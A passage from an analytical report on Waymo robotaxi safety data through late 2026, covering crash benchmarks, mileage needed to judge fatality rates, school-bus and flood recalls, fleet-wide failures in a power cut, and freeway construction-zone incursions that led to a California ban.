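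That is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although the two benchmarks are very different. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the police figures by nearly half, and it weights the benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area without correcting for underreporting, but they left out Waymo crashes too minor to report. Their method gives a 76% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%, so the choice of benchmark matters more in a single city than in the total.

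The weak point of their method is that it relies on judgement. All three authors had to agree on difficult cases, using narratives that companies often redact. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records and found them for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of the others. They consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because someone has to request payment. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims over its first 3.8 million miles, according to Waymo. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, the reductions were still 86%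 and 90%. The larger reduction in property-damage claims in the later study might reflect better driving, but it could also be due to the small numbers of claims, and Waymo collaborated on the research.

The Los Angeles Times found a falling crash rate in Los Angeles, but this is harder to interpret because the federal reporting threshold rose in June 2025 and the newspaper may have counted all reported crashes. Waymo (2025) says its property-damage crashes can't be compared with human benchmarks under the new threshold, and it dropped that comparison. Injury and airbag crashes must still be reported, so the tables above shouldn't be affected. Waymo's injury rate in Los Angeles was 0.90 per million miles up to September 2025, then 0.89, 0.93 and 0.72 in the next three quarters, so any improvement there is recent.

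### Deaths and the mileage problem

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate λ, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

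n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ

which is 275 million miles. Waymo was within four million miles of that at the end of June 2026, and at its pace of about four million a week it passed the mark in early July.

But RAND's figure assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 711 million with three. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports up to December 2024. Any later fatal crash that Waymo counts would be among its three crashes with serious injury or death, so there were at most three by June 2026, apart from cases still awaiting a police report.

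Waymo may now have driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, although it says it hasn't. RAND used a national death rate that includes freeways, whereas Waymo counts the cars involved in crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The difference would be significant if Waymo's cars were in none or one, but not if they were in three, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in three or fewer about 15% of the time.

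Showing a trend in deaths would take far longer. Estimating a fatality rate to within about 20% requires roughly 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred, which would take Waymo about 42 years at its current pace.

Waymo has therefore looked for indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but they are no evidence about deaths that only a driverless car would cause, such as a death caused by mistakenly pulling over after hitting somebody.

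In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo's total of pedestrian injury crashes rose from five to six between its December and March releases, so this crash was probably the sixth. Human drivers would have had about 81 by then, so one more crash hardly affects the comparison. But investigators want to know whether the car should have been driving differently near a school, and an average can't answer that.

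### Objections to Waymo's figures

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveats that catastrophic crashes are few and that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Critics also want more independent evaluation, since much of the data comes from Waymo. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review, that its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This answers the criticism well for crash counts but less well for mileage, where outsiders have to trust Waymo's figures.

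Waymo's injury rate may also be low partly because its cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. So empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries. They could affect the trend only if the share of empty miles changed much over time, and Waymo doesn't publish that share.

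The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this on the grounds that it reflects how people actually drive, which is fair if the question is whether its taxis reduce injuries. The reduction would be smaller compared with sober, attentive drivers, but it is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Time of day might also skew the comparison, because Waymo's published benchmark doesn't adjust for it. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. About 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because robotaxis drive more at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than the company claims.

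Human crash rates also change. Waymo's June 2025 files are labelled "2022 benchmark", but Teoh and colleagues found that the police-reported crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.55 per million miles in 2022 to 2.03 in 2024, while in Phoenix it rose from 4.21 to 5.55. An outdated benchmark would therefore make Waymo compare too favourably with human drivers in San Francisco and too unfavourably in Phoenix.

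Most of these objections concern how much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers, and none would plausibly erase a difference this large. They matter less for whether the cars are improving, since the same biases apply in each period. Missing data is a bigger problem for that question. The comparison doesn't yet cover Waymo's newest cities, including Miami, Dallas and Houston, or its 2026 freeway incidents, in which Waymo says no car hit anything.

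## Failures in new cities, bad weather and emergencies

Waymo's crash rate leaves out most of the failures that drew regulators' attention in 2025 and 2026, because the cars usually hit nothing. They drove past stopped school buses and into flood water, and hundreds stopped in the street during a power cut in San Francisco. In one case, a car crashed after it lost sight of a police officer directing traffic.

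### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side). In September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. It passed the stop arm and then a second safety device near the children, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A federal investigation began on 17 October and covered an estimated 2,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

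Atlanta's school district counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos in which a Waymo car crosses a double yellow line at least three times. The Austin district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 more cases, all since classes began in August. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. The district said that Waymo refused.

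Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars to make way for buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was sometimes treated as an obstacle to the bus, and it drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Engineers investigated a rise in such cases in October. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and in December formally recalled 3,067 cars that already had the correction. It linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the fault.

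This is the danger Zhao and colleagues described, that an update can make the cars worse at something even while the overall trend improves. But the faulty release can't explain every case. The Atlanta cases began in May, three months before it, and the two districts had counted 25 by 20 November, about twice as many as the citations Waymo traced to the fault. The cars probably had at least one other problem with school buses.

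In December Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). But Waymo received another citation in Austin on 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more violations that month and one on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. In the video from 19 December, a car slows but doesn't stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 cases, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

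Austin therefore had five violations in about six weeks of classes after the fix, compared with 19 in about 13 weeks before it. At the earlier rate, it would have had about nine in those six weeks, and the chance of five or fewer would have been roughly one in eight. The fix probably reduced violations but didn't end them.

In early December, the Austin school district had also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for testing, and Waymo spent four hours there with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed.

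The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, described in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car. The car was right to stop, and the staff member's answer was wrong, although software that reliably recognised the lights would not have needed human help. The district counts this as one more school bus violation, but a better rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented it.

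### What the continuing violations imply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). By late January the school districts had publicly reported only about eight cases after the fix. Five were in Austin, and Atlanta's total had risen from six to nine, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). If NHTSA counted all 25 earlier cases, it must know of many later ones that the districts had not reported by then.

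Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could have either risen or fallen, because Waymo's cars drove roughly 70 million miles between May 2025 and the fix and roughly 190 million in the year after it. The rate fell by over 60% if slightly more than half of the incidents came after the fix, but it more than tripled if nine-tenths did.

Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. If the rate in Austin just after the fix had continued, that city alone would have produced about 15 in the school weeks since then. If Waymo's claim is complete, later changes fixed the problem that the recall had not. But police don't cite the company for every failure, and they issued no citation for the first known case of the August fault, on 22 September.

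Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations Austin's school police had issued, or about one in 300. Travis Pickford, the force's assistant chief, accepted that this looked like a small share, but said about 98% of drivers who received one violation in the first semester didn't receive a second.

Pickford's comparison treats Waymo's fleet as one driver. This is unfair because the fleet drives much farther than one person. Waymo's Austin cars drove 4.4 million miles in the last quarter of 2025, about as much as 1,800 people would in a quarter if each drove 10,000 miles a year. The comparison is still a fair way to judge learning, because a correction that doesn't work leaves every car with the same problem.

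The violations were discovered in Austin and Atlanta, the two newest cities in Waymo's crash comparison, but this is weak evidence that operating in a new city caused them. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024. Waymo had put the faulty release on all its driverless cars, so similar failures may have happened in Phoenix or Los Angeles without anyone recording them.

### Flooded roads

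On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The driving system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

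The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars. The affected software went back to March 2022, so the fault had probably been there for four years and more than 200 million driverless miles.

Under Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, a few rare faults should stay hidden this long. But the hazard may be less rare than the fleet's total mileage suggests. Waymo had started driving without a human in San Antonio only around November 2025. Its cars might meet a flooded fast road once in 200 million miles of the fleet's earlier driving and far more often in a city with heavier rain. In that case Koopman's side has the better explanation, because the expansion raised the rate of a failure that had rarely shown up in the old cities.

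Waymo left the cause blank in the notice. One possible reason for the software's rule is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, while slowing down and continuing is sensible for a shallow puddle. If that was the reasoning, the failure resembles Cruise's in 2023, when a rule that suits most minor crashes led a car to drag a pedestrian.

The restrictions made the cars less likely to encounter floods but didn't improve how they responded to them. They also depended on Waymo predicting where water would collect. About a month later, an empty car stopped in flood water in Atlanta and Waymo paused its service there, Roy and Gomes reported for Reuters. The company also paused service in Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

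Waymo's first remedy was inadequate whichever type of road the Atlanta car was on. If it was on a fast road, Waymo's limits had failed to keep it away from a known hazard. If it was on a slow street, the problem extended beyond the "higher speed roadways" covered by the recall notice. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

As part of its defence, Waymo told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*) that it provides over half a million trips a week in some of the country's most challenging driving environments. At that volume, a fault that affects one trip in a million appears about once every two weeks, so a few cars can be flooded even if the average failure rate over all trips is very low. But that average is a poor guide to the risk during a storm, when a car is much more likely to meet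 the conditions it handles badly.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

In December 2025 a power cut hit San Francisco, where Waymo had already driven tens of millions of miles. Hundreds of its cars stopped abruptly and caused gridlock, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). CBS News also lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 among the problems with Waymo's software. Waymo knew that date in advance, but the case is much weaker evidence because CBS News doesn't describe what the cars did.

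A city can handle scattered failures more easily than simultaneous ones. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about four get stuck each day, and more than ten get stuck only about once a year. If a single cause stops them all together, all 4,000 get stuck on an average of one day in 1,000, and none on the other days. Both cases average four stuck cars a day, but in the second, tow trucks and ambulances may be unable to get through on the day all the cars stop.

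Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If n cars each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars, the variance of the number that fail is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets equals 1 when ρ is zero, and about 41 when ρ is only 0.01 and the fleet has 4,000 cars. In the second case, a day of driving by the fleet provides about as much evidence about the failure rate as a day of driving by 98 cars that fail independently.

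Putting another thousand cars in San Francisco increases the miles driven there but not the number of power cuts, so a company learns less from the extra cars than the added mileage suggests. If a large power cut hits each city once every five years, a company in ten cities will experience about two a year, however many cars it runs. Entering more cities would give it more experience of power cuts but would also expose more cities to its mistakes.

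On the other hand, a single power cut can provide hundreds of recordings of cars facing the same problem. These could help with Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, though they would be much less varied than recordings from hundreds of separate power cuts. Engineers can also use them to simulate power cuts with different traffic, but this helps only with later power cuts. Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but each decides separately, so they don't all make the same one.

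Events that affect many cars at once can also overwhelm the staff who help them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a normal day 400 cars each need one 30-second answer an hour from remote assistance. Four people can handle that. If every car then needs an answer at every dark traffic light, and reaches one every two minutes, the company needs about 100 people. A system that works well on ordinary days could therefore fail when many cars need help at the same time. Remote staff can also give wrong answers, as in the Austin school bus case, and they probably make more mistakes when rushed.

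Crash figures hardly reflect these failures, because a stopped car rarely hits anything. California's new rules on reporting immobilised cars should eventually provide better evidence.

### A police officer hidden from view

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped completely at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. This account of the crash comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the recall notice on the car news site AutoSpies.

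Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Correcting the August school bus fault had taken eight weeks from the first known case. Waymo filed the hand-signal recall on 19 November, the same day as another about closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

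Waymo described the two recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That explanation fits the freeway problem better than the problem with hand signals, because police officers direct traffic on the ordinary city streets where Waymo has worked for years. FOX 7 Austin had reported by January that the city's police saw problems with how the cars responded to officers' hand signals.

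Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, argues that this kind of failure will keep appearing because driving depends on social interaction as well as rules. People wave each other through junctions, read each other's faces and improvise when the traffic lights fail. He asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer diverts it onto a road it isn't allowed to use. He thinks there are "a million more what-ifs" but expects companies to solve them as they come up, "recall by recall".

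Those two claims are hard to reconcile. If there are a million separate problems, recalls will never get through them, even at one a day. His optimism makes sense only if many of the problems share a solution. The hand-signal fix could cover little more than police officers at intersections, or it could be more general. Software that remembers an instruction after a lorry hides the officer might also remember a road worker's flag or a stop sign hidden by a van.

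### Driving on too soon and waiting too long

In the school bus, flood and hand-signal cases, the cars often detected the hazard and slowed or stopped, but then drove on when they should not have. In the power cut, they stayed stopped when they should have moved for other traffic. These are opposite mistakes, and correcting one may make the other more common.

The school bus fault illustrates the trade-off. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses. Waymo changed the software to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. This narrow fix probably has few side effects. Making the cars more reluctant to move in all uncertain situations might have prevented some of the other failures too, but it would have left more cars stuck in traffic.

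Bishop and Bloomfield assume that correcting one fault leaves the others unaffected. This is reasonable when faults are separate software errors, but not when two kinds of failure depend on the same judgement about how long to wait. Engineers could then keep reducing one kind while the other grew, and the total might hardly fall. To avoid this trade-off, they have to make the software better at telling apart situations that call for long and short waits.

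Waymo's cars seem to do better when the right response is simply to brake. In the January crash in Santa Monica, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures come from Waymo, so investigators may reach a different conclusion.

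This contrast supports part of Cummings' argument that AI lacks the contextual reasoning needed to deal with uncertainty. Waymo's cars have the fast and accurate perception needed to brake for a child, but knowing that an officer's order still applies after a lorry hides him requires some understanding of what the order means. However, Waymo has changed its software to handle that case, and if the change also works for other hidden signals, engineers may be able to add the missing understanding.

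### Which failures were new

Human drivers have dealt with school buses, floods, power cuts and police officers for generations, so none of these situations was new to the world. The fleet created the closest thing to a new situation when hundreds of cars running the same software stopped across one city during a power cut.

| Failure | How new was the situation? | Time from first known case to fix | Failures after the fix |
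|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Known, since Waymo already had software for school buses | 8 weeks for the August 2025 fault | About 8 that school districts had reported by late January 2026, and more in NHTSA's count |
| Driving into floods on fast roads | Probably new to the fleet as a failure | Same day for the temporary limits | A car in flood water in Atlanta about a month later |
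| Stopping in a power cut | Probably new to the fleet on that scale | – | – |
| Disruption during fireworks | Known, since the event is annual | – | – |
| Driving on when an officer is hidden | Known in general, but the hidden officer may have been new | 6 months | Too early to judge in November 2026 |

This list gives some support to the steady-fall view. Most of the situations are familiar, and Waymo changed its software or operating limits in response to the three failures that led to recalls. In January Peña said Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, they had about 12,000 encounters in the six school weeks after the fix, and the eight known violations amount to one violation per 1,500 encounters. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the encounters are nationwide and the known violations come from only two cities.

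Waymo's school bus and flood cases injured nobody, but the bus cases are too few to show that the risk of a collision is low. With 33 known violations in the two cities and no collisions, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as 9%, using the same calculation as RAND's for deaths. The true figure is probably far lower, since the car's sensors keep scanning for pedestrians as it passes a bus.

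Koopman's view holds up better on the timing of the failures and on the fixes. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles before the flood and hand-signal recalls, and the flood happened in a city they had only recently entered. He suspects that fixes often don't work, and he is right about school buses. The Atlanta flood suggests he was also right about the first flood remedy. But he expects many new failures to come from local customs, roads or weather. Floods fit that description, but school buses and police officers don't, because they are everywhere.

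The answer also depends on whether we count situations or causes. The school bus violations all involve one familiar situation, so they look like repeats. But they had at least two causes, a misjudgement about who was in whose way and a wrong answer from a remote worker, and the cases from before August 2025 probably had a third. If we count situations, Waymo seems to have a few persistent problems that engineers are gradually solving, but if we count causes, new faults seem to keep appearing within old problems.

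The number of failures before a correction works may matter more to the steady-fall view than either count, since Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises in proportion to it. If the 33 known school bus violations came from three faults, each fault caused 11 failures on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 faults and 100 million miles, the limit would rise from 3.7 to about 40 failures per million miles if every fault took 11 failures to correct. Most faults are surely easier to fix, since Waymo would otherwise have more crashes. But the school bus fault was easy to describe, buses are common, and the district gave Waymo real buses to test with. Faults in rarer situations will give engineers fewer chances to check whether a correction works.

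## Freeway construction zones, 2025 to 2026

Waymo opened freeways to paying passengers in November 2025. This tests the two views more cleanly than expansion to a new city, because Waymo added one type of road on a known date, after years of preparation. Both views imply new failures at first, so the test is how well the fixes work.

### Preparation and launch

Until 2024, Waymo's cars used freeways only with a safety driver. That year the company began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix with employees as passengers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In March 2024 the CPUC approved passenger service on Bay Area freeways, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

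A month later, a driverless Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in a coned-off area beside a Highway 101 ramp. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closed road. Waymo said the first car's only other route was the freeway, which its driverless cars did not yet use in the Bay Area. The company took up to 30 minutes to clear the lanes. The cars were moving slowly, but several had mishandled the same cones at a freeway entrance.

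The public service began in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, then expanded to Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and his co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "the edge cases are different".

Most freeway miles are simple because everyone travels in the same direction and hardly anyone is on foot. The rare situations are harder because they develop at high speed. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared, California's threshold for hard braking, needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 12.5 metres from 25 mph. So at 65 mph it has to recognize a lane closure from almost seven times as far away. Stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous.

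### The spring incursions and the first recall

Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. One car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into zones that road authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The notice also mentions "other events" without counting them, so 13 is a minimum.

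Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in one of the May incidents. He told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs with police in the distance (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

The notice shows that Waymo had already restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents, although press accounts usually describe the May pause as its first of the year. The restriction lasted until the company introduced measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area incursions 29 days after the last one in Phoenix.

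Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), Waymo's report to the agency is dated 12 June and covers 3,871 cars. Press reports gave the number as "3,800" or "nearly 3,900". The recall applied only to cars that could drive on freeways without a human.

The return date also varies between accounts. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. But Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Waymo probably drove without paying passengers first, although the notice doesn't say so. It started updating the software on 16 June, and the last driverless car received the update on 29 June.

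### How the software chose the closed lane

According to the notice, a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" because the software gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fails to recognise the zone, or both. The notice doesn't name the other hazards.

Waymo hasn't published the calculation, but a simplified planner shows how each fault could produce the same mistake. Suppose the software gives every possible path a cost and takes the cheapest:

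cost = w_h × (danger from other traffic) + w_c × (closure crossed)

The weights w_h and w_c set how much danger and closure crossings count towards the cost. When a lorry is merging towards the car, staying in lane has a danger of 0.3 and crosses no closure, so its cost is 0.3w_h. Swerving between the cones has a danger of 0.1 but crosses a closure, which counts as 1, so its cost is 0.1w_h + w_c. The car swerves into the construction zone whenever w_c is less than 0.2w_h.

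Engineers can correct this priority fault by raising w_c. But if the software doesn't recognise the closure, it counts the closure as 0, and the swerve always gets the lower penalty, however large w_c is. A very high weight might also make the car refuse to cross a line of cones when a road worker waves it through.

Waymo's June update addressed both faults. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. It also improved how the car responds to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it might be in a construction zone. Outside the software, Waymo changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that enters one. These changes were much broader than the limits on flood-prone roads.

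### The autumn incursions and the ban

Eight more Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three did so on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers summarises. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the last three incidents came three days after the company changed its operational design domain to keep its cars away from freeway closures.

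The eight presumably include three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Engadget reports that they did so on separate occasions, but in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman described a single incident on 5 November.

The next day, a driverless Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break that the California Highway Patrol was running to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, police cars slow down across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them. Video shows the car speeding past stopped traffic and trying to get around the patrol cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their vehicles.

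This was a different failure from driving into a closed lane. There were no cones and probably nothing to suggest a construction zone, so June's improvement to how the cars respond to emergency vehicles may not have applied. A driver had to understand that the police were slowing down on purpose and that other cars should not use the open gap beside them to pass. Waymo's software had a similar problem with the hidden police officer in May.

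The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, using a power it had gained in April, and made the decision public on 17 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. The DMV said the Burlingame incident came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (WOKV, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

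The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, so it bars cars with nobody at the wheel from California freeways. Some reports say that Waymo can't test on the state's freeways at all, but the company told CBS News that it would keep testing freeway driving with trained staff in the driver's seat. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

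Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in the other states, where the DMV has no authority. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had freeway service in five of them. Its second freeway recall, filed on 19 November, includes the sixth generation of its driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

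Waymo said "unusual circumstances" can lead a car to enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, The Straits Times reports. On 30 November, its only remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

### Incursions per freeway mile

Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage, so any rate depends on a guess about the freeway share of its driving. The fleet drove roughly 90 million miles on all roads between the freeway launch and 18 May. At about four million miles a week, it drove another 60 million between 29 July, when the press reported its return to freeways, and 9 November. The table shows incursions per million freeway miles for different assumed shares.

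| Share of miles on freeways | Launch to 18 May (13 incursions) | 29 July to 9 November (11 incursions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a tenth of their miles were on freeways, they drove into closed lanes at least twice as often per freeway mile as they had injury crashes per mile overall. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it provides no human rate to compare with these figures.

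Comparing the two periods is more useful than the rates themselves, because the unknown share cancels out if it stayed the same. If so, the autumn rate is about 27% higher than the earlier one. This difference could easily be chance, but a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the figures. If the June fix had halved the true rate and the incursions were independent, there would have been only about a 1 in 50 chance of 11 or more of the 24 falling in the later period.

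The incursions weren't independent, though. The 13 in the spring happened on three days, and six of those in the autumn happened on two. When a closure is missing from the company's information, every car that takes the same route can make the same mistake within a few hours. Counting each day as one failure gives three in the spring and at most seven in the autumn, too few to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

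Two other biases could make the autumn look worse than it was. The spring count leaves out the unnumbered "other events", and the freeway share probably rose after Miami and Austin joined. But the second recall counts only from 1 October, so any incursions in August and September would be missing. The known figures are no evidence that the June fix lowered the rate, though it may have.

### What 10,000 construction zones a day can show

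In May, Waymo said its cars pass more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At the fleet's mileage then, that is about one every 55 miles. Construction zones are therefore too common to count as rare cases for Waymo, and its cars must handle nearly all of them without trouble.

If the cars had passed 10,000 construction zones every day since the freeway launch, they would have passed about 1.9 million by 18 May, and the 13 incursions would amount to one in about 145,000 zones. That greatly understates the freeway rate, because the 10,000 include zones on surface streets, while the 13 incursions were all on freeways. If 1% of the zones were on freeways, the rate would be one in about 1,450.

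Even that denominator may be too large, because a construction zone on the hard shoulder, behind a concrete barrier, hardly tests whether a car will stay out of a closed lane. A zone that closes the car's own lane tests this properly, and one that closes the lane beside it does so when something else pushes the car sideways. A better denominator would be the number of such closures Waymo's cars met on freeways, but Waymo has published only the combined total. That total also can't show a trend, because there is no matching figure for the autumn.

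Experience with a situation on one type of road may not carry over to another. Waymo's cars had passed huge numbers of construction zones, yet they had 13 incursions on freeways within about six months of the launch. This weakens Waymo's argument that driving is fundamentally the same everywhere, at least when the car has to weigh one hazard against another at high speed.

### A new type of road or a fix that failed

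Bishop and Bloomfield's theory allows for a jump in failures when software enters a new mode of use. The June recall fits this well, since the priority fault involved freeway hazards and appeared soon after the cars began carrying the public on freeways.

The theory doesn't predict a fast recovery either. If a tenth of the fleet's miles were on freeways, the fleet had covered about nine million freeway miles by 18 May and about 15 million by 9 November, so the N/(eT) limit would have fallen by only 40%. There were slightly more incursions in the autumn than even a 40% fall would predict, but with so few separate days the difference could be chance.

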